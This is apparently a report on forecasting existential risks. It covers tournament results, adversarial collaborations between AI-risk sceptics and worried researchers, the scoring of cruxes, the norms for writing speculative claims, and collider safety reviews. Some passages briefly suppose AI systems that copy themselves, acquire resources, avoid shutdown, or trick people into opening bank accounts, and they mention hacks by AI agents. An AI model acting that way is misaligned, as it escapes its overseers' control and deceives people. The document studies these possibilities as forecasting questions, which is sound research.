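Paying people for accuracy is easy when a question resolves within a year or two, but impractical when it resolves in 2100. For the distant questions, the organisers tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Accuracy about other people's forecasts is easy to measure, but it isn't the same as accuracy about the world. If everyone in the tournament shared a mistake, the bonus would reward the participant who best predicted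 that mistake.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For forecasts about a single cause, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
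| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the disagreement was hardly unique to AI.

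Forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common physically, so forecasters' disagreements probably come partly from their general sense of how fragile the world is, and only partly from what they know about each threat.

The groups also disagreed more about 2030 to 2050 than about later decades. Clancy converted the pandemic forecasts into annual risks. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the population, the experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050, about six times the superforecasters' 0.06%. After 2050, both groups' forecasts imply about 0.05% a year. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so a few people's opinions could have produced this pattern.

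### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for reasons to keep their existing views on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

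That explanation may be right, but the evidence also fits others. Someone with excellent reasons to expect a disaster in 2070 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People surrounded by worried colleagues could easily overestimate how common the worry is without being biased about the risk itself.

Careful reasoners can also fail to converge if they start from different priors. Suppose an expert who puts a risk at 6% and a superforecaster who puts it at 1% hear a new argument and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 2. The expert should move to 11.3% and the superforecaster to 2.0%. Both have responded to the argument in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 5 percentage points to more than 9. Discussion narrows a gap more when one person has evidence the other lacks, or persuades the other to judge the existing evidence differently.

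Some participants posted more mundane explanations under the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most of their dozen or so teammates used anonymous usernames. Another had changed their mind in many good conversations, but perhaps never in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

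Selection into the field may also explain some of the original gap, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas or unusually patient.

A more basic problem appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When the researchers asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, the answers were about six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for a percentage. One of the Institute's employees thought the wording would have affected tournament participants less, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would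 change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. A median of 1% therefore depends partly on how the question was worded, as well as on what people believe.

### Scoring the first answers

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on questions in the experts' own subjects. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

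Both groups' forecasts were most clearly too cautious on AI. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition-style problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached its actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
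| AI reached its actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had expected a gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

These four results are closely related, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. If they amount to a single surprise, the better guide is the ratio of the averages of the two columns, which modestly favours the experts' view of AI progress, by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would give a ratio of about 65 to 1, but that method assumes the results are independent.

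Forecasters overestimated progress in clean energy, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for clean energy.

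Despite their skill and months of work, individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, which made it easy to score well with these rules.

Combining the forecasts helped much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people's errors cancelled out others'. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. So on short-range questions, a tournament can improve accuracy even if the participants still disagree, as long as somebody takes the median of their forecasts.

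### Does skill at short range carry over?

The people who did best on the first 38 questions did not agree about extinction. The Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk, so short-range accuracy is little help in deciding whose estimates of those risks deserve more weight.

Some forecasting skills probably carry over to long-range questions. A person who looks up past frequencies, notices overconfidence and revises their estimates after bad news should do better on most questions. Some short-range outcomes also share a cause with long-range ones. Anyone who thought AI was safe for now because progress would be slow should have become more worried when the Olympiad result arrived ten years early.

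But an estimate of extinction also depends on things that no short-range question tested, such as whether people can control a very capable system and whether governments would react in time. Somebody who always expected powerful AI, and expected it to stay under control, has learned little from an AI's gold medal. Research on forecasting skill also covers much shorter periods. In one major project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) cites a study in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question, but were much less accurate than over two years or less.

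The lack of a correlation is also only weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because thirty-eight questions are not many and those about unlikely events reveal little about skill. One commenter on the tournament pointed to several forecasters with especially strong records in another contest who put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed these forecasters because he shared their concern.

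More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the evidence will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view only slightly, by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that was the likely outcome.

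The Institute has also set up a longitudinal panel, which asks experts about AI progress repeatedly. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can show whether people who were badly surprised revise their later forecasts, which is a useful check on whether their stated probabilities respond to events at all.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to persuade people because the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern about AI. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The Institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. The same team later published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

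The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 people whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

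Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the risks of AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion became combative.

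The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason related to the underlying argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

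Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides simply hadn't understood each other, because participants had plenty of time and could summarise each other's arguments well. The project was small, and the researchers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how a typical sceptic or a typical AI researcher would respond. But if 80 hours of reading and conversation don't close the gap, another open letter or explanatory essay probably won't.

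Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory. These scholars could usually run an experiment together, which people who disagree about extinction can't do.

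### How to score a crux

The 2023 project's main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and spent about an hour each on the four that looked most promising.

A crux is valuable if learning the answer would change someone's mind a lot, weighted by how likely each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. If it is, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, a change of 18.8 percentage points. If the answer is no, she will raise it to 29.7%, a change of 4.7 points. Her average change is

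(0.20 × 18.8) + (0.80 × 4.7) = 7.5 percentage points.

The Institute's own formula is more elaborate but follows the same idea. Under that formula, such a question is roughly 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the people in each group had a question that was roughly that informative.

Some alarming events make poor cruxes. A sceptic whom the researchers call Eve thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. But her 3% estimate of an AI catastrophe would have stayed the same whether or not the attack happened, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a guide to the project's data, gives the question a score of zero for her. Dramatic events that are very unlikely also score badly. If the worried participant above would raise her estimate from 25% to 90% after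 an event with a 0.1% chance, it would change by only about 0.13 percentage points on average.

It is much harder to find a question that will bring two people closer together. A consistent person can't expect to raise her estimate on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. If a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic who puts it at 1% agree on how likely an event is, neither expects to change their estimate on average, so the gap between them should stay at 24 points on average. The gap can shrink on average only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

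Suppose the worried person thinks an event is 40% likely, and would move to 40% if it happened and 15% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them would then be 34.5 points if the event happened and 14.5 if it didn't. If the true chance is halfway between their two forecasts, at 25%, the average gap is

(0.25 × 34.5) + (0.75 × 14.5) = 19.5 points.

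The event would increase the disagreement if it happened, but it probably won't happen, and then the worried person will have to give ground.

The best question the project found for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while a no would reassure the worried side, because several more years would have passed without this danger appearing. For the median pair of opponents, though, the expected gap would shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

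The hacks by AI agents in 2026 come fairly close to the demonstrations the sceptics asked for, but they don't settle the METR question, which also concerns copying and shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would take very little effort and would show whether they respond to evidence as they predicted.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The most informative questions often differed between the groups. For the worried participants, they concerned progress in research on controlling AI, while for the sceptics they concerned new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Faster economic growth and most advances in AI's abilities, which people often argue about in public, would have done little to change either group's views.

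One reason is that the sceptics already expected AI to become very powerful. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. Suppose a sceptic's entire 0.12% estimate depends on such AI arriving. Complete certainty that it will arrive would raise the estimate only to

0.12% × (100/90) = 0.13%.

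Faster progress could still matter more than this if it left people less time to prepare. But news that AI has passed another test won't raise a sceptic's estimate close to 20%.

The disagreement was also much smaller over a longer period and for a wider range of harms. The researchers asked for the chance that at least one of three things would happen in the next 1,000 years: extinction from AI, a halving of the population because AI pursued the wrong goals, or a severe fall in human well-being. The median answer was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics. The two groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

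The choice of question therefore affects how extreme each side looks. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which AI permanently controls billions of people. One reader of the summary thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on it misleading. But definitions don't explain most of the gap between the two sides' forecasts for the period before 2100. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

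Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They think these expectations reflect a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

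Both starting points are reasonable, and neither side could refute the other's with a forecast for 2030. Choosing between such comparisons means choosing a prior, which helps explain why so much discussion had so little effect. The participants' social circles may matter too. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That makes sense for one person, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group may respond to new evidence very slowly.

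The project did produce an unusually clear record of the disagreement. It shows that the two sides mostly agree that AI will eventually become powerful, which an observer might not have realised before, and that they disagree about speed, control and the response. The participants also wrote down how particular events should change their estimates, so it will be harder for them to claim in 2030 that they had always expected what happened.

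### Threats that nobody has listed

Tournament organisers can only ask about threats that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify more of the possible threats from advanced AI. They worry about what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones.

Their model is a US exercise in which a government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never occurred. One scenario places a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and specifies the weight of the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Insurers must estimate the property damage, the interruption to business and the cost of treating injured workers.

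Carpenter and colleagues would make this a regular process for AI. A team of writers would describe possible catastrophes in detail, including their causes and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Finally, decision-makers would combine these estimates into summary figures, and the process would start again with new scenarios.

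Suppose the writers produce three separate scenarios. The underwriters give the first a 1% chance per year and a loss of $50 billion, the second a 0.2% chance and a loss of $400 billion, and the third a 0.05% chance and a loss of $2 trillion. The expected annual loss is

(0.01 × 50) + (0.002 × 400) + (0.0005 × 2,000) = $2.3 billion.

An analyst who counted only disasters that had already happened would have put it at zero. The rarest scenario contributes the most to the total, so the answer depends heavily on the probability that is hardest to estimate. The sum is also valid only if the scenarios don't overlap. If the second is a more detailed version of the third, adding them counts some of the risk twice.

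Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the writers, which seems the most important part of the design. People often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although adding details cannot make it more likely. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a catastrophe is therefore badly placed to judge its probability. Separating the two roles could also reduce excessive fears, since an underwriter may find that a frightening story requires several improbable steps.

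They support the proposal with a mathematical model in which repeated rounds turn unimagined events into imagined ones. Under the model's assumptions, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on history alone. But they report no trial with real writers and underwriters. The terrorism exercise shows that insurers can produce figures for an imagined attack, but not that those figures are accurate. Insurers also know what buildings and medical care cost, but nobody has comparable prices for human extinction.

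As a first test, two teams of underwriters could independently estimate the probabilities of the same set of scenarios, which can be done before any catastrophe happens. If their estimates regularly differed by a factor of 100, adding up the probabilities would give decision-makers a total that looked precise but meant very little. The scenarios might still be useful, because a government can prepare for a threat it has imagined even if it doesn't know how likely the threat is.

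## Which rules of writing and review make speculative claims checkable?

Readers can't estimate a scenario's probability or properly criticize the argument for it if its author never says what would count as the scenario happening. Someone who writes only that a technology "could pose serious risks" can't be proven wrong, and critics can't identify which step in the reasoning failed. Communities that study distant threats have developed several habits to prevent this.

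### Four unwritten norms

Effective altruists who work on the long-term future tend to follow four norms, which most academics and officials follow much less or not at all.

1. If a question is worth investigating, it is worth using made-up numbers to investigate it.
2. Speculative reasoning is worth doing.
3. People's credences are usually accurate enough to help guide action, even on very strange questions.
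4. If an argument leads to a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical, something has probably gone wrong.

Critics object most to numerical probabilities. The journalist Nathan Robinson calls the probabilities in arguments about AI risk "made-up" and "meaningless", and the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can judge some claims only in vague terms, such as "possible" or "extremely likely". The UN's climate panel tells its authors to give probabilities only when enough evidence and agreement support them. The usual reply is that people have to set priorities anyway. Someone who ignores a threat is treating it as unlikely, and others can argue with that judgement more easily if it is stated as a number.

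Suppose a person puts the chance that the United States will still exist in 2100 at 98%, and gives the same figure for California still being a US state. These answers imply that the country has no chance of surviving without California. People have countless beliefs with logical connections they haven't noticed, so their credences about distent events probably contain many such errors. But if the person had said "almost certainly" both times, probably nobody would have spotted the mistake. The example supports writing numbers down more than acting on them.

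The norm against conclusions that are both speculative and fanatical looks the most ad hoc. If an expected value calculation showed that charities should spend all their money on escaping a computer simulation that humanity may be living in, most effective altruists would be happy for somebody to study the question, but they wouldn't hand over the whole budget. A critic can fairly say that effective altruists stop trusting expected value when they dislike the answer.

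One defence is that a fanatical conclusion is evidence of a mistake. Suppose a community examines 1,000 speculative arguments, and two of them justify spending everything on one cause. If errors lead 3% of the others to a similar conclusion, there will be about 30 false cases and two true ones, so any one of them has a 6% chance of being right. Few people have examined most of these arguments, so there may also be good objections that nobody has found yet.

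That is a good reason to check the argument again, but it doesn't fully justify the norm. If the project would be a million times as valuable as the alternative, a 6% chance of being right still makes it 60,000 times as valuable on average. Waiting for more evidence is sensible while more is likely to arrive, but many people would refuse to spend everything even if they expected none. They could say common sense does better than calculation on such questions, but to show that, they would need a reliable way to judge their own credences, which they doubt they have.

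The norm seems to respond to the kind of evidence people have. If an AI with the abilities of a 15-year-old tricked people into opening bank accounts for it and tried to copy itself to another computer, effective altruists would probably become much more willing to put everything into AI safety, even if they thought their chance of success had fallen. The norm is easiest to defend as a rule for when to stop and check. It would be less ad hoc if people said in advance what evidence would satisfy them, because otherwise they can use it against any conclusion they dislike.

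### Showing where a belief comes from

A probability is more useful when readers know what it is based on. Muehlhauser (2017), then at Open Philanthropy, used the term "reasoning transparency" for writing that helps readers decide how much to change their minds. He recommended that writers open with a summary that links to the detailed arguments, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

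Muehlhauser lists more than a dozen kinds of support a writer might have for a claim, from a careful reading of studies they are qualified to judge, to a quick skim of studies they aren't, to a source they can no longer remember. In a report on insomnia, he wrote that one measure of sleep "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees well with a better one. In a report on consciousness, he warned that he had held his four main assumptions before he began. He had become more convinced of them during the research, but thought confirmation bias might be the reason.

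This approach can also address much of the complaint about false precision. Muehlhauser cites David Roodman's work on the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859. Roodman raised his best estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade, and widened his 95% confidence interval from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6%. A reader who saw only the two best estimates would know that the estimated risk had roughly doubled, but not that Roodman had become less certain.

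Full transparency takes a lot of work. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of a single malaria charity has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought most analysts shouldn't go so far. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* also rejects the goal of explaining every decision, though the funder still wanted to share its findings. That is understandable for an organisation that makes many grants, but the funder's choices affect which threats researchers study, so outsiders have good reason to want the explanations.

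### Labels and their side effects

An easier habit is to put an "epistemic status" at the top of an essay, a short note about how far to trust it. The blogger muflax seems to have started the practice in *Epistemic State*, not wanting to delete old essays after a change of mind or let readers mistake them for current views. The writers Gwern Branwen and Scott Alexander later took it up. The labels in *Epistemic status*, a forum explainer, include one in which the writer admits to "highly motivated reasoning" and another in which the writer calls the essay rambling and sometimes sentimental.

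These labels are hard to compare because some give a degree of confidence and others give a reason for it, such as how long the author spent on the research. In *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, Raemon (2018) suggested building labels into LessWrong. The top-rated reply supported the idea only if authors had to choose from a fixed list.

Epistemic status labels can also excuse carelessness. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel admits that she began using them as "a hack" to publish half-baked ideas, though she still thinks they are honest and useful. Her argument is reasonable if she would never have published the idea without a label, but much less so if she would have spent another day checking it first.

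The journalist Ezra Klein raised a more serious problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The forum post *Communicate your epistemic status shifts* quotes his worry about essays that open with "epistemic status, 60%" and continue with 5,000 words of aggressive argument. The label should make readers more careful, but they may instead trust the author more for seeming self-critical. Researchers could test this by giving people an essay with a hidden flaw, showing the label to only half of them, and comparing how many in each group find the flaw.

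The post suggests reporting changes in belief instead. Suppose an author writes that a new study raised her credence from 20% to 40%. Her odds rose from 1/4 to 2/3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A reader who started at 1% and agrees with that ratio can move to 2.6%. If the author had reported only the 40%, the reader couldn't have separated the study's effect from her prior.

A commenter on the post points out that a confidence label makes little sense for some arguments. If someone supports a project because it has a 1% chance of saving trillions of lives, the argument already includes a 99% chance of failure, and it isn't clear what adding "60% confident" would mean. The commenter would rather have the author name the assumption most likely to be wrong, which would show critics where to start. She could say, for example, that the case depends on AI improving very suddenly,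 that she is 60% confident it will, and that better evidence on this may become available.

### Impressions and deference

Authors can also say how much of a belief is their own. An independent impression is what someone would believe if they gave no weight to other people's opinions, though they can still use other people's arguments. An all-things-considered view also takes those opinions into account. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea seems to have originated in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, whose author complained that it had no accepted name. EA Forum adds that few people used the distinction until about 2017, when Katja Grace and others revived it.

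*EA Concepts* advises people to share their impressions before they adjust to one another. Suppose three researchers' impressions of a risk are 2%, 4% and 30%, which average 12%, and each later speaker moves halfway towards the average of the figures they have heard. If they speak in order from the highest impression to the lowest, they report 30%, 17% and about 13%, an average of 20%. In the opposite order they report 2%, 3% and about 16%, an average of 7%, so speaking order alone changes the group's average nearly threefold.

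People may still want to defer to others when they act. A researcher might think a permanent dystopia is more likely than extinction, and say so in discussion, yet choose a career that reflects her colleagues' doubts. A reasonable argument against deferring is that if everyone acts on the same averaged view, they may all work on the most likely threat and neglect the others. People who follow their own impressions will spread out, which works best when they can see which problems already have enough people.

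### One claim, rewritten

Suppose an author writes, "A new crop disease could easily destroy civilisation, and experts are worried." A critic can hardly check this claim, because it gives no date, probability or reason. The table shows how the author could improve it by applying one rule at a time. All the facts and figures are invented.

| Rule | What the author now writes | What a critic can now ask |
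|---|---|---|
| Define the event | "By 2050, a fungus will halve the world's wheat harvest for three years, and civilisation will collapse and never recover." | Why wouldn't people grow other crops? |
| Give each step a probability | "A fungus that can infect most wheat: 10%. If so, three halved harvests: 20%. If so, collapse: 5%. If so, no recovery: 10%." | Why is collapse as likely as 5%? |
| Say what supports each step | "I read the research on past outbreaks closely. Two plant breeders advised me on the harvests. The last two steps are guesses." | Does any past famine support the guesses? |
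| Separate impression from deference | "My own impression of the harvest step was 60%. I lowered it to 20% because both breeders thought farmers would replace their seed quickly." | Did the breeders rely on the same study? |
| Say what would change the estimate | "If trials by 2030 show that farmers can replace most seed within two years, I will lower the harvest step to 5%." | Would such trials represent poorer countries? |

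The probability of the whole chain is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with the word "easily". Successful seed trials would lower it to one in 40,000. Even one in 10,000 looks more precise than it is. If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from about one in 120 to one in 810,000. The author should give that range and open with the weakest point, which is that she has only guesses about what would happen after the famine.

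The first two steps also give a 2% chance that three wheat harvests are halved. That would be a terrible famine whether or not civilisation survived, and it is the best-supported part of the claim. A government could sensibly pay for seed trials without taking a view on whether civilisation would end. Readers of the original sentence could easily miss this more modest claim because of the more dramatic one.

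### From habits to a code

Clear writing helps only if somebody checks it. Readers of online forums often rely on votes, but the researcher Rohin Shah warned in *rohinmshah's Shortform* that he would find significant errors in a fair share of highly rated posts. *Norms and features for the Forum* proposes paying reviewers, probably including outsiders, to examine posts that aim to greatly change the community's views. The post says that its ideas would make posting harder and that nervous newcomers should ignore them.

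Navaie proposes a stricter system in the same code for AI safety research that sets out the disclosure levels for hazardous work. A paper scores 0 on each of the code's eight principles if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper clearly meets the standard. Scorers who can't decide between two scores must give the lower one. The table summarises what a paper needs for a 2.

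| Principle | What the researchers must do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Release enough code, data and test methods for others to examine the work, or explain what they are withholding and when they will reconsider |
| Full reporting | Report failures as well as successes, disclose funding, conflicts of interest and special access, and provide a public way to correct errors |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Define success clearly, compare results with a suitable baseline, and test whether they hold up under other conditions |
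| Independent verification | Have outsiders replicate or attack the central claim, or give them what they need to do so |
| Care of research materials | Keep the data and code in a permanent archive that records each version |
| Red-teaming | Attack the system in a planned way to find its weaknesses, and report which attacks worked |
| Uncertainty accounting | List the assumptions and unknowns, the remaining risk, and what would prove the claim wrong |
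| Decision relevance | Say what the result does and doesn't imply, and how a decision-maker should use it |

Navaie first lists the eighth and last principle as "epistemic hygiene", which includes labelling conjecture and appointing a devil's advocate, but the scoring guide replaces it with decision relevance. A team could therefore follow the original principle fully and still get a low score.

Navaie tested the scoring on eight influential papers about AI alignment. He scored most of the material himself, and a second person independently scored three of the papers. That gave 24 pairs of scores, of which 83% matched. Some matches would happen by chance, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. His version weights a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. The result was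 0.79, meaning the scorers' weighted disagreement was about a fifth of what chance would produce.

This is encouraging, but 24 pairs is a small sample. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement would run from about 64% to 93%. They came from only three papers, so the real uncertainty is greater. Agreement also shows only that two people can apply the rules the same way, which they could do even if the rules measured nothing important.

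The papers all scored zero on full reporting and uncertainty accounting. Navaie writes that independent verification was also "near zero across all groups", but he reports averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. The scoring rules may partly explain the mismatch, because a paper can get a 1 for strong checks by its own team. A clearer summary would have been that most papers had internal checks and few, if any, had outside ones.

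In a separate pilot, Navaie checked ten papers for five simple signs of good practice. He did all the scoring himself.

| Practice | Share of papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| Reports results completely | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
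| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0% | 0–27.8% |

Independent verification may still occur in the field even though none of the ten sampled papers had it. If 27.8% of all papers in the field had been independently verified, a random sample of ten would still include no verified papers about 4% of the time. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. But the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, and with only ten papers, one person's scoring mistakes could easily matter as much.

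The measure also misses most replication attempts by other teams, because these usually come after the original paper, which therefore can't cite them. To find out how often anyone checks these claims, researchers would need to search the later literature and compare the rate with another field's. The 90% figure for limitations is similarly hard to interpret, because almost any substantive discussion counted, a standard Navaie calls deliberately low.

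A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two scorers, is under way. It should give a better picture of what researchers do now, but it won't show that the code improves their work. To test that, Navaie proposes comparing similar papers that do and don't follow the practices to see which hold up better when others try to replicate them. A journal or funder could then apply the code to some projects and not to others.

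### What strict standards might silence

Researchers could also meet the code's formal requirements while ignoring its purpose. Navaie's main answer is to choose some important claims at random for outside checking. If a journal checks 10% of papers, a dishonest author loses on average only when the penalty for being caught is more than ten times the benefit of cheating. The checks also take honest authors' time and money. Large companies can spare both much more easily than a student can, so Navaie wants funders to help pay for the checks.

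The greater worry is that strict standards will keep real warnings from being published. Suppose researchers have 100 early warnings, of which five are real, and a strict review rejects 90% of the false ones and 40% of the real ones. About ten false warnings and three real ones get through. The share that are real rises from 5% to 24%, which makes each published warning much more credible, but the review has also rejected two real warnings.

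Navaie tries to avoid this by asking less of early work. Someone with an exploratory idea only has to label the conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. The full code applies when people use a claim to justify releasing an AI system or making a policy. That includes claims of danger, so the code shouldn't favour false alarms.

Authors can't control how others use their work. A politician may quote an exploratory essay the week it appears, before anyone has checked it. Some warnings could also never pass the strictest test if "replication" meant repeating an experiment. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria couldn't ask another laboratory to build one to test their claims. For claims like these, independent verification has to mean that other experts look for flaws in the argument, with access to all of its steps.

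## Which institutions let outsiders and dissenters correct the experts?

The people best able to find a flaw in an argument about a distant threat usually work on the subject, and they often have something to lose if the argument fails. A physicist who understands a new particle collider probably hopes to use it, and a researcher who knows the case for an AI catastrophe in detail may have a job that depends on that case. Outsiders have less at stake, but they may not understand the argument well enough to find its flaws. Institutions need to give outsiders enough of the insiders' knowledge, and enough standing, for their objections to count.

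### How physicists reviewed their own colliders

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its heavy-ion collider in 2000, it asked a group of physicists whether the machine could destroy the Earth. The main worry was a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The reviewers had strong theoretical reasons to think no such particle could form. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

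On their most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival only kept the risk below that limit. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected, and later guessed at how they had come to misread their own result. If the collider were certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous particles on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if the collider's risk were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous particles would be one, and the Moon would have had a chance of

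e⁻¹ = 37%

of surviving. So the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe and very weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk.

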